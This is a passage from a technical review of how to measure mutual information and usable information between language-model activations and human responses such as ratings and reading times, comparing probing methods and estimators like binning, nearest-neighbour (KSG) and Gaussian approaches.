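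*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true mutual information between the input and every layer of the original network stayed at ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats throughout training. The network's units are strictly increasing functions, so for almost all weights each of the 4,096 input patterns produces a different activation vector. When the paper's estimates used narrower bins, the curves flattened towards this value. With continuous inputs, the true value would have been infinite. ReLU networks are a partial exception because setting negative values to zero can destroy information. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) proves that their mutual information can be finite even for continuous inputs.

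The curves still reflected a real change during training. Activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together and began to share bins, which lowered the estimate. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews the debate and explains that the binned quantity measures this clustering, although it fails as an estimate of mutual information.

In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) avoided the problem by training networks whose activations take only a few values, so that they could calculate the information exactly. They found compression in the output layer every time, in the last hidden layer with tanh units, and in no hidden layer with ReLU units, so both sides had been partly right. But when the layers had many units, as a language model's layers do with their thousands, the networks lost no information even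 at low precision.

### Where the result does not apply

The theorem covers the whole last-token vector of a decoder-only transformer, but researchers often use something else. The proof does not cover bidirectional models such as BERT, as Słowikowski and Majewski note, so what Pimentel and colleagues originally assumed is still an assumption for those models. Several other departures from the theorem's conditions matter less than one might expect.

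In a one-directional model, the vector at word t carries at most I(H;S≤t), where S≤t is the text up to that word. In "The dog that chased the cat barked", "dog" depends grammatically on "barked". The model processes "dog" before "barked", so the vector at "dog" can't determine the distance between them. The exact value is therefore lower at earlier positions, but it is still the same for all models that preserve the same words. For reading times the loss may be small, since someone reading word by word hasn't seen the later words either.

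Averaging activations over tokens can lose information. For example, averaging the input embeddings loses word order. The theorem does not cover averages at later layers, where each vector already reflects its context. But Słowikowski and Majewski cite earlier methods that reconstruct text from a single pooled vector, which suggests that pooling often keeps most of the information.

Developers often quantise models, storing their weights at low precision to save memory. This breaks the theorem's conditions, but Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 8-bit or 4-bit weights, and SIPIT recovered every test prompt from two 4-bit models. Rounding the activations themselves can cause collisions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss found none with 8-bit activations but 1,713 colliding pairs with 4-bit ones, mostly in the deeper layers. These collisions reduce I(H;A) only if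 people respond differently to the texts that collide.

A single unit stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, so it can't distinguish 100,000 prompts. If a researcher sorts d units into m bins each, the mutual information can't exceed d log m, as Lorenzen and colleagues point out. With 30 bins, this limit is 4.9 bits for one unit. For a layer of 4,096 units with only two bins each, it is 4,096 bits, far more than the entropy of any human variable here. The mutual information can therefore differ between models for single units, but mostly not for whole layers, even with coarse bins.

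Adding noise makes nearby vectors hard to tell apart, so the information depends on how far apart the model places the vectors for different texts. For a single noisy unit, Goldfeld and colleagues show that the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. But if the noise always moves a vector by less than half the distance between the closest competing vectors, SIPIT still recovers the text exactly.

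### Whether a restriction rescues the measure

A defender of the measure can reply that nobody works with the exact value. Real studies use single units, bins, noise or a limited predictor, which is why their results can differ between models. This reply has some merit, since the binned estimates in the bottleneck debate revealed clustering, a real property of those networks that the exact value would not have shown.

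But the restricted quantity is no longer I(H;A), and unlike I(H;A), it can depend on the scale of the activations. If a researcher adds noise of a fixed size to a layer, doubling all the activations would increase the measured information, even though the next layer could halve its weights and compute exactly the same outputs. Scale also affects comparisons between layers. The closest prompts in Llama-3.1-8B were about 600 times further apart in the last layer than in the first, so noise that makes prompts indistinguishable in the first layer might leave them easy to tell apart in the last. A researcher could rescale the layers before adding noise, but the result would then depend on the chosen scale.

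The reply is more convincing when the restriction is part of the system under study. Goldfeld and colleagues trained their networks with the noise in place. When recognising handwritten digits, a network with a little noise made as many errors as one without (50 on average), and the errors rose to 86 only when the noise was four times as large. Lorenzen and colleagues used the precision at which their networks ran. Neither approach transfers easily to existing language models, because their developers trained them without such noise and they run at a precision high enough to separate every prompt tested so far.

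The remaining option is to restrict how the activations are read. Pimentel and colleagues ended by recommending that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information instead of how much is present, but they did not define ease of extraction. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses deliberately limited decoders and describes the result as closer to usable information than to Shannon information. Unlike an arbitrary bin width, such a limit can be justified, because a model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract from the earlier ones.

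## Information that a limited predictor can extract

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the idea of a limited reader precise. A researcher first chooses a predictive family, V, which is the set of predictors that count. Each predictor takes the activations A and returns a probability for every value of H. Logistic regressions form one such family, and neural networks of a fixed size form another. A predictor's score is its cross-entropy, the average of −log q(h|a), where q(h|a) is the probability it gave to the response that occurred. Let H_V(H|A) be the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family achieves with the activations, and H_V(H) the lowest that any achieves without them. Usable information is the difference:

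I_V(A→H) = H_V(H) − H_V(H|A).

The family must let a predictor ignore the activations, so any distribution a predictor can return after seeing A must also be available without A. Under this condition, usable information is never negative, and it is zero when H and A are independent. If the family includes every possible predictor, the two lowest cross-entropies are the true entropies, and usable information equals I(H;A).

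### How it differs from mutual information

The unit in the earlier example takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It shares 1 bit with people's answers because they accept a sentence exactly when the value is 0. A logistic regression can only make acceptance steadily more likely or steadily less likely as the value rises. Neither trend improves the prediction here, so the usable information for logistic regressions is zero.

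Suppose the next layer computes the unit's absolute value. A logistic regression can predict every answer from that value, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information, and Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage. In their example, someone with unlimited computing power could learn as much from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but any realistic reader can use the content only after decryption.

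Measuring only the information that a limited predictor can extract avoids the problem with injective models. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) compare BERT with a table that assigns each sentence a unique integer. Both have the same mutual information with any property of the sentence, but a simple predictor can predict far more from BERT's vectors. Usable information can therefore differ between layers, between models, and between a trained network and a random one. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole datasets and argue that the amount of structure in a dataset depends on the observer's computing power.

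Usable information also depends on the direction of prediction. In the example, an acceptance means the unit is at 0, and a rejection means it is at −1 or 1 with equal probability. A logistic regression with three outcomes can express this, so the answer provides 1 bit of usable information about the unit, even though the unit provides none about the answer. Researchers therefore have to report which variable they predicted from which.

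### Fitting two predictors and subtracting

To estimate usable information, a researcher fits two predictive models on training data. One, q₀(h), ignores the activations, and the other, q₁(h|a), uses them. The researcher then scores both on n held-out rows and subtracts:

Î = (1/n) Σ [log q₁(hᵢ|aᵢ) − log q₀(hᵢ)].

For yes/no answers, q₀ is the acceptance rate in the training data. Suppose people accept half of the sentences, so q₀ has a loss of 1 bit. If a logistic regression on the activations has a held-out loss of 0.70 bits, the estimate is 0.30 bits. If the sentences carry 0.531 bits of information about people's answers, as in the earlier example with noisy judges, the regression has extracted a little over half of that information.

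An individual term in the sum can be negative. This means that the predictor would have done better on that row by ignoring its input (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026). The held-out average can also be negative, usually because the second model has overfitted.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, propose the same calculation as an estimator of ordinary mutual information, and call it the difference of entropies. Research on prosody, the melody and timing of speech, has used it this way. A model's cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, so on average

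Î = I(H;A) + D₀ − D₁,

where D₀ is the amount by which the loss of q₀ exceeds H(H), and D₁ is the amount by which the loss of q₁ exceeds H(H|A). Neither can be negative, but either can be larger, so the estimate can be too high or too low. If the researcher knows H(H), then D₀ disappears and the estimate becomes the lower bound that Pimentel and colleagues used. This is nearly the case for yes/no answers and six-point ratings, because a few hundred independent responses are enough to estimate their entropy well. It is not the case for reading times, whose distribution the researcher has to model. If q₀ is a Gaussian and q₁ can take a skewed shape, q₁ will fit reading times better even when the activations are pure noise. The rule that both models must come from the same family prevents this.

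McAllester and Stratos tested the estimator on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats. It gave 104.2 nats, even when they fitted distributions of the wrong shape, while the best of six other estimators gave 62.0. But they tuned every estimator against the true value, which is impossible with real data. On English sentences and their German translations, their estimator gave 54.7 bits, and on shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero, it gave −2.6 bits. An error of 2.6 bits is small relative to 54.7 bits but larger than the 1 bit that a yes/no answer can carry at most. Errors should be smaller when the model predicts one response instead of a whole sentence.

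The same number therefore estimates both I(H;A) and usable information, but with different errors. The error for I(H;A) is whatever information the predictor misses, while the error for usable information comes only from the fitted models falling short of the best in their family. Xu and colleagues prove that the second error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size if the family is simple enough, but their guarantee is loose. For a linear predictor with 10,000 independent rows, and with H and A scaled to length 1 or less, it only ensures that the error is below about 0.3 nats with 90% probability. Actual errors are probably much smaller, but many of the effects in this field are also below 0.3 nats.

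### From R² to bits

Researchers who use linear regression already measure something very close to usable information. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) defines a neural representation as "linearly readable information". The researchers used a public dataset of magnetic signals from the brains of three people listening to ten hours of audiobooks, and fitted linear maps from these signals to the activations of language models. Untrained models scored very poorly. Exact mutual information could not distinguish them from trained models if the models are injective.

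The conversion to bits uses R², the share of the variance in H that a predictor explains. Suppose that the family consists of Gaussian distributions whose mean is a linear function of the activations and whose variance is free. The activations reduce the unexplained variance from σ², the variance of H, to σ²(1 − R²). The calculation is then the same as for the noise limit, with R² in place of ρ:

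I_V(A→H) = −½ ln(1 − R²) nats.

If predicted and observed behaviour have a correlation of 0.3, then R² is 0.09 and the usable information is 0.047 nats, or 0.068 bits.

| Correlation | R² | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.486 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.198 |

Converting R² into bits only rescales it, but this puts the result on the same scale as results for yes/no answers or nonlinear predictors. On held-out data, R² should be calculated from the squared prediction errors, because squaring the correlation gives too high a value if the predictions have the wrong scale or average.

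When H is Gaussian, D₀ is zero, so the formula also gives a lower bound on I(H;A). When H is not Gaussian, the formula's result can exceed I(H;A). For example, if activations predicted yes/no answers, coded as 1 and 0, with an R² of 0.9, the formula would give 1.66 bits, although the mutual information can be at most 1 bit. Logistic regression avoids this problem for yes/no answers, and taking logarithms of reading times should reduce it for them.

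Xu and colleagues describe a case where the Gaussian has a fixed variance. Usable information is then proportional to R² times the variance of H, so it depends on the units. Measuring reading times in milliseconds instead of seconds would multiply it by a million. Letting the Gaussian's variance vary, as above, removes this dependence.

### What the predictor learns by itself

A flexible predictor with plenty of data can score well even if the activations are not organised around the human variable. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect for part-of-speech tagging. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones. A probe can learn the random tags only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference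 between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe on its first layer reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on the second layer than on the first, but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because a probe can identify the word more easily there.

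I think accuracy on a control task depends on both the probe and the activations, because a random tag is a function of the word, and activations usually make the word easy to identify. Control tasks assume that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned this assumption after a probe built from a prompted language model scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that this probe did little learning of its own.

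With human data, this kind of control works only where items repeat. If a word recurs in a story, every occurrence can have the same random reading time, which a predictor can memorise. In a set of word ratings each word occurs once, so no predictor could guess the random rating of a held-out word, and the control would always look reassuring. The control labels should also preserve any irrelevant structure in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted an outcome that was more common early in a model's written reasoning than late, so one of its controls shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A reading-time study could likewise shuffle times among words at the same position in their sentences.

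Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly account for how much data a probe needs to learn to predict labels from activations. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain on all the labels sent so far before each new batch, and each batch roughly doubles the total. The description length is the total number of bits sent, so it is long when the probe needs many examples to learn the relationship, even if the final probe is accurate.

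Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%) when it used ELMo's word embeddings, which don't reflect context, but encoding the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with only 173 for the real ones. In a separate test on the first contextual layer, replacing ELMo's trained weights with random ones lowered tagging accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but increased the description length from 192 to 294 kilobits. Description length was much more stable than accuracy when they changed the probe's size or random seed.

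Unlike description length, usable information assumes that the best predictor in the family has been found and ignores how much data that took. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) connects the two by measuring how much information a learner with a given prior can extract after a given number of examples. This quantity can be negative, and with unlimited data it converges to the usable information of the learner's family. When examples were very scarce, BERT's long vectors made the learner's predictions worse. Human datasets often have only a few thousand distinct words, so a low score may reflect too little data rather than a lack of information in the activations.

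### What the activations add to a baseline

Long and rare words take longer to read, and almost any layer reveals a word's length and frequency. Researchers therefore usually want to know what the activations add to a baseline of such simple facts. Hewitt and colleagues show that scoring the activations and the baseline separately, then subtracting, can mislead. For example, a layer might encode parts of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Because most words are unambiguous, the layer would predict parts of speech worse than word identity alone, even though it contains exactly the information that word identity lacks.

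Their alternative, conditional probing, fits one predictor on the baseline B and another on B and A together:

I_V(A→H | B) = H_V(H|B) − H_V(H|B,A).

Subtracting a baseline's score and conditioning on the baseline give the same result for exact mutual information whenever the activations determine the baseline, as Pimentel and colleagues proved. The results can differ for a limited predictor. Hewitt and colleagues used both methods to measure how much information about parts of speech ELMo's layers add to its word embeddings. Subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the embeddings already supplied.

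For a linear Gaussian predictor, the conditional value is ½ log₂[(1 − R²_B)/(1 − R²_AB)]. If length and frequency explain 20% of the variance in reading times, and adding the activations raises this to 25%, the activations add 0.047 bits. The result depends on how the baseline enters the predictor. If reading times follow the logarithm of frequency and B contains only raw frequency, the logarithm that a linear predictor gets from the activations will count as added information. Giving the baseline predictor flexible functions of length and frequency is safer.

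*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that a score also needs an upper reference point. Garg measures how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling the probe's R² recovers. The floor is the R² achievable from simple inputs, and the ceiling is the R² achievable from the full input. Garg tested this on a transformer that combines the results of several studies, a task for which both reference points can be calculated exactly. When the data changed, R² for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the gain from conditional probing roughly halved. But the ceiling had also fallen, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the gap. R² fell because the data had become less informative, and the representation was about as good as before.

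Noise in human responses further lowers the highest R² a predictor can reach. An R² of 0.09 is close to the maximum if the stimulus explains 10% of the variance in people's responses, but only a tenth of the maximum if the stimulus explains 90%. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of what language models represent, including geography and the truth of statements, and found that the input text alone largely explained some of the results.

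### Similarity between two systems

So far H has been a single measurement, but Almudévar and Ortega use usable information to compare two whole layers. They distinguish two kinds of similarity. Functional similarity concerns a task, such as naming the object in an image, and researchers often test it by stitching. They train a simple map from a layer of one network to a layer of another, then use the rest of the second network to finish the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that any increase in the loss equals the usable information about the task that the second layer has beyond the first. Stitching often works in only one direction, so they require it to work in both for the layers to count as functionally similar.

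Representational similarity compares everything that two layers encode. To measure it, the researcher predicts each layer's activations from the other's and takes the lower of the two R² values. The result depends on which maps from one layer to the other the researcher allows. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 image classifiers, similarity was lowest when the maps could only rotate or reflect the activations, higher when they could also rescale them, and highest when they could be any linear map plus a constant. Scores from representational similarity analysis, a standard method, closely tracked the similarity measured with rotation, reflection and rescaling (R² = 0.91), which suggests that the method implicitly assumes a particular family of predictors.

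High representational similarity nearly always came with high functional similarity, but many pairs of layers did the same task well while encoding their inputs differently. The experiments included no transformers or language models and compared only networks of the same broad type, so it is unclear how far the numerical results apply to other cases.

In this framework, reading times can serve as the task but not as a layer, because nobody could reconstruct thousands of activations from one number. Two layers may be equally useful for predicting reading times while differing in most other respects. A two-way comparison needs a much richer record of the person, such as a brain recording.

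### Whether the choice of predictor decides the answer

One objection is that the result depends on which predictors the researcher allows, a choice that Pimentel and colleagues avoided by always preferring the best probe. This choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one model has the unit with values −1, 0 and 1, and another has the on/off unit from the first example, which shares 0.278 bits with people's answers. With logistic regression, the first model scores zero and the second scores 0.278 bits. If the predictor can also use the square of the unit's value, the first scores 1 bit and the second still scores 0.278.

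Hewitt and colleagues reply that choosing a family of predictors means stating a hypothesis about the form of the relationship. On this view the two rankings don't conflict, because one concerns the information a linear predictor can extract and the other what a quadratic predictor can. Almudévar and Ortega likewise call the choice a "crucial design freedom".

Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond linear regression*, discuss how to choose a predictor for relating features to brain activity. A researcher who wants to know whether a recording contains any information about a feature can use the most powerful predictor available. A researcher comparing the layers of a network should use a limited predictor, because a powerful one could compute the later layer's features from the earlier layer and hide the difference between them. Ivanova and colleagues also argue that a predictor's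 complexity matters more than whether it is linear.

Measuring what a chosen family of predictors can extract works well for comparing layers or models, provided that the researcher chooses the family before seeing the results. It works less well for claims about how human-like a model is in absolute terms, because nothing about people makes linear predictors the right choice. The model's own output stage sometimes suggests a family. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares what a linear probe can extract from a layer with what the output stage extracts from it, and treats a gap between them as information that the model has not yet fully expressed in its output. Models have no such stage for predicting reading times or ratings.

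Reporting results for several families of predictors is a sensible precaution. For yes/no answers, a larger family can raise the usable information but not lower it, because the baseline already reaches the true entropy. For reading times, a larger family can also lower the usable information, because a more flexible distribution improves the baseline too. If one model has more usable information than another under every family, from linear to flexible, the choice of family matters little. If the order changes, the models differ in how they arrange the information, and a single number in bits would not show that.

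## Estimators for variables with few dimensions

Usable information depends on which predictors the researcher allows. When the human variable is a single number and the model variable is one or a few units, the researcher can instead try to estimate I(H;A) itself. The older methods count points in bins, measure distances between points, or assume that the data are roughly Gaussian. Human and model data can easily violate each method's assumptions.

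### Binning

The most direct method divides the range of H into K_H bins and the range of A into K_A bins, which turns the data into a table like the one in the acceptability example. The researcher counts the pairs in each cell and puts the observed frequencies into the definition of mutual information. If n(i,j) of the N pairs fall in cell (i,j), and n_H(i) and n_A(j) are the row and column totals, this "plug-in" estimate is

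Î = Σ [n(i,j)/N] ln [ N n(i,j) / (n_H(i) n_A(j)) ].

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, note that the binned estimate converges to the true value if the sample first grows without limit and the bins then shrink. With a finite sample, the estimate has two opposing errors. Binning discards detail, which can only lower the information. Chance variation raises the estimate, because even when H and A are independent, some cells hold more samples than expected, and the formula includes this unevenness as dependence. Since the estimate is never negative, these chance errors can't average out to zero over repeated samples when H and A are independent.

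The size of the upward bias follows from a classical result about entropy. If a variable has K possible values, the plug-in estimate of its entropy is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N) nats. Mutual information equals H(H) + H(A) − H(H,A), where the last term is the entropy of the pair, which has K_H × K_A possible values. The three errors combine to give

bias ≈ [(K_H K_A − 1) − (K_H − 1) − (K_A − 1)] / (2N) = (K_H − 1)(K_A − 1) / (2N).

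With 10 bins per variable and 200 samples, the bias makes two independent variables appear to share 81/400 ≈ 0.20 nats (0.29 bits) of mutual information. A real correlation of 0.3 between Gaussian variables corresponds to 0.047 nats, less than a quarter of that. Reducing the bias to 0.005 nats would take about 8,100 independent samples, more than many human datasets contain. Using fewer bins also reduces the bias greatly, to only 0.0025 nats with 200 samples for a yes/no answer and a unit that is either on or off.

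One remedy is to subtract the expected bias. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, calculated it for recordings of neurons, where data are usually scarce. But their formula requires the number of cells that can occur, and it subtracts too much if cells with zero probability are counted. Paninski (2003) found that when data are scarce, even "bias-corrected" estimates are likely to remain biased, and standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error.

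The method fails on raw activation vectors. Every stimulus gives a distinct vector, so if each stimulus has one response, every column of the table contains a single observation. Each response then looks fully determined by its vector, so the estimate equals the whole entropy of H in the sample. In the version of the acceptability example where nine people in ten give the expected answer, injective activations carry 0.531 bits. The plug-in estimate would be 1 bit, and shuffling the answers at random among the sentences would not change it.

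### Clusterings and chance overlap

A researcher can keep the counts manageable by sorting the vectors into a small number of clusters. Suppose people have sorted words into categories such as birds and furniture. The researcher runs a clustering algorithm on the words' activations and measures the mutual information between category and cluster, as one study of human and model concepts does. Results usually appear in normalised form, on a scale from 0 to 1. One common version is

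NMI = I(U;V) / √(H(U) H(V)),

where U is one clustering and V the other. Another version divides by the ordinary average of the two entropies.

Normalising mutual information doesn't remove the bias. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) assigned data points to clusters at random, 10,000 times for each number of clusters, and compared the results with a fixed "true" clustering. The average normalised mutual information (NMI) rose steadily with the number of clusters, so a random solution with seven clusters would tend to score higher than a random solution with three. The effect was strongest when there were few points per cluster.

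Their remedy is adjusted mutual information, which subtracts the value expected by chance:

AMI = (I(U;V) − E[I]) / (√(H(U) H(V)) − E[I]).

E[I] is the average mutual information over all random reassignments that keep every cluster the same size. No simulation is necessary, because

E[I] = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₙ (n/N) ln [ N n / (aᵢ bⱼ) ] P(n),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are the sizes of cluster i in U and cluster j in V, and P(n) is the hypergeometric probability that they share exactly n points. AMI is 1 for identical clusterings and averages zero for random ones.

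If every word has its own cluster, reassigning the words does not change I, so E[I] equals I and AMI is zero. This is better than the plug-in estimate, which is at its maximum. But AMI would still be zero if the vectors perfectly reflected the human categories, because it depends only on which words share a cluster, not on how close their vectors are. The result therefore depends on the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters as well as on the activations.

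Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, also object to the denominator. Suppose people divide words into two equal categories and a model's clusters split each category in half. The clusters determine the category, so the mutual information is the full 1 bit, but the clusters' own entropy is 2 bits and the NMI is only 0.71. Jerdee and colleagues propose dividing by the entropy of the reference labels alone, which here gives 1. This seems the better choice for comparing several models against fixed human categories, because the denominator is the same for every model. The ratio is also easy to interpret as the fraction of uncertainty about the human category that the model's clusters remove.

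Jerdee and colleagues also replace the chance correction with "reduced" mutual information. They imagine sending the true labels to someone who already knows the clusters, and they count the bits needed to send the table of overlaps, which the standard formula ignores. When every object has its own cluster, that table alone reveals all the labels, and counting its bits brings the result down to zero. In their tests on networks, the traditional measures gave higher scores to algorithms that found too many groups. However, *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) points out that neither the adjusted nor the reduced version can be read simply as the information two variables share.

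### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues avoid bins altogether. Their estimator, known as KSG from their initials, judges dependence by how closely the data points crowd together:

1. For each pair (hᵢ, aᵢ), find its k-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two pairs is the difference in H or the difference in A, whichever is larger.
2. Count the other pairs whose value of H lies within that distance (n_H), and separately those whose value of A does (n_A).
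3. Average over all pairs to get

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_H + 1) + ψ(n_A + 1)⟩.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, and the angle brackets mean an average. If we treat ψ as a logarithm, each pair contributes ln [ kN / ((n_H + 1)(n_A + 1)) ], which compares the number of points that are close in both variables with the number expected under independence. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and k is 3. If n_H + 1 is 60 and n_A + 1 is 50, the expected number is 60 × 50/1,000 = 3, which equals k, so the contribution is zero. If the two values are instead 30 and 25, the expected number is only 0.75, and the contribution is ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

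KSG uses the same distance to estimate all three entropies. If each were estimated separately from nearest neighbours, the distances would differ and the errors would not cancel. When Kraskov and colleagues tested KSG on independent variables, the average estimate was zero to within statistical error for every distribution they tried, although they could not prove that this always holds. This accuracy on independent variables is a large advantage over binning, because many of the dependencies between human behaviour and model activations are weak.

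Small values of k make the estimate noisy, while large values blur fine structure. Kraskov and colleagues recommend setting k to between 2 and 4, or much higher when the aim is only to test for independence.

KSG assumes that both variables are continuous, but ratings are discrete. On a six-point scale many people give the same rating, so distances between ratings are often zero and the neighbour counts become ambiguous. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), a paper on interstellar gas clouds, warns that such duplicates can cause significant bias. Kraskov and colleagues break ties by adding noise of around 10⁻¹⁰, and found this satisfactory in every case. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the nearest-neighbour approach to data that mix the two types.

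KSG also has trouble with skewed variables. On one very skewed distribution, it failed on the raw values but gave excellent results after Kraskov and colleagues took logarithms. Taking logarithms doesn't change the true mutual information but can improve the estimate, so it is sensible to do this to reading times first.

The method's main weakness is strong dependence. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, trace it to the assumption that points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood. When A nearly determines H, the points lie close to a curve, and most of the rectangle around any group of neighbours is empty. The method spreads the points over the whole rectangle and so underestimates how concentrated they are. A second version of KSG, which uses rectangles instead of squares, can never return more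 than

ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k,

because at least k points lie within range in each variable. With 1,000 samples and k = 3, this ceiling is 5.65 nats, however strong the dependence, and large errors begin well below it. The sample size needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the true information.

Gao and colleagues correct for this by fitting a smaller, tilted rectangle to each group of neighbours. The correction helps, but *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015) notes that it relies on a hand-tuned threshold and has no theoretical guarantee.

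This failure should rarely matter for human responses, because noise limits how much information they can share with the activations. It matters more for features that the text determines, such as dependency length, and for comparisons between the units of two models.

### Gaussian methods

If H and A are single numbers with a joint Gaussian distribution, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is now their correlation. For vectors, the researcher uses canonical correlation analysis. This finds a weighted sum of the human variables and a weighted sum of the activations that correlate as strongly as possible, then a further pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on until the smaller set of variables runs out. Writing ρᵢ for the correlation of the i-th pair,

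I(H;A) = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²).

For example, canonical correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.144 + 0.047 = 0.191 nats. When H is a single number, there is only one canonical correlation. Its square is the R² of a linear regression of H on the activations, so the formula is the same as the earlier conversion from R² to bits.

This approach needs very little data. For independent Gaussian variables with d_H and d_A dimensions, the bias with N samples is about d_H d_A/(2N) nats. With one dimension each and 200 samples, the bias is 0.0025 nats, compared with 81 times as much when each variable is divided into ten bins.

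However, the formula only detects linear relationships. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) tested it on Gaussian vectors with ten dimensions each. It matched the true mutual information until they cubed each component of one vector, and then it failed. Cubing is invertible, so it did not change the true value. If two standard Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.9, their mutual information is 0.83 nats. Cubing one of them lowers the correlation to 0.70, and the formula gives 0.33 nats. As the original correlation approaches 1, the true value grows without limit, but the formula never gives more than 0.46 nats after cubing.

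A rank-based variant, called the Gaussian copula method, solves this problem. The researcher replaces each value with its rank, divides by N + 1 to get a number between 0 and 1, and converts that number to the matching quantile of a standard Gaussian. The correlation of the converted values goes into the same formula. Cubing preserves the order of the values, so it doesn't change the result. A copula is what remains of a joint distribution once the shapes of the individual variables have been removed, and the method assumes that it is Gaussian. If it isn't, the formula gives a lower bound on the true information in a large sample, because no joint distribution with the same correlation has more entropy than a Gaussian.

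Ranking the values doesn't help when the relationship changes direction, as with the earlier unit whose middle value meant "acceptable". With several units, the researcher ranks each one separately, so the result also depends on the model's axes.

*A robust estimator of mutual information for deep learning interpretability* (Piras, Peiris and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the Gaussian assumption by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the data. The method adds components until the fit to held-out data stops improving, refits the mixture to random resamples of the rows, and calculates the mutual information of each fit. The spread of the results gives an error bar. With 200 samples from distributions whose mutual information was known, the estimates agreed well with the true values and took about a second. For a categorical human variable such as a yes/no answer, the method fits a separate mixture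 to the activations in each category. Resampling rows treats them as independent, so for reading times it would be safer to resample whole texts or people.

In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) compared estimators on 40 tasks with known mutual information, using 10,000 samples for each. The table gives average estimates in nats for some of these tasks. In the "dense" tasks all the variables correlate with one another, while in the "sparse" tasks only two pairs of variables do and the rest are noise. In the spiral task, an invertible map twists the sparse data.

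| Task (dimensions of each variable) | True value | Histogram | KSG | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (1 and 1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dense Gaussian (5 and 5) | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Dense Gaussian (25 and 25) | 1.3 | 9.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Sparse Gaussian (5 and 5) | 1.0 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Sparse Gaussian (25 and 25) | 1.0 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Sparse Gaussian, spiral (3 and 3) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

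The histogram's estimate of 9.2 nats is ln 10,000, the value it gives when every sample falls in its own cell. KSG misses most of the information in the large sparse task, probably because the irrelevant dimensions determine which points count as neighbours. A layer in which only a few units relate to reading times would pose the same problem. One of the main attractions of mutual information is that an invertible map leaves its exact value unchanged, but the spiral results show that such a map can change the estimates considerably. Long-tailed distributions were difficult for every method, and Czyż and colleagues regard them as an open problem.

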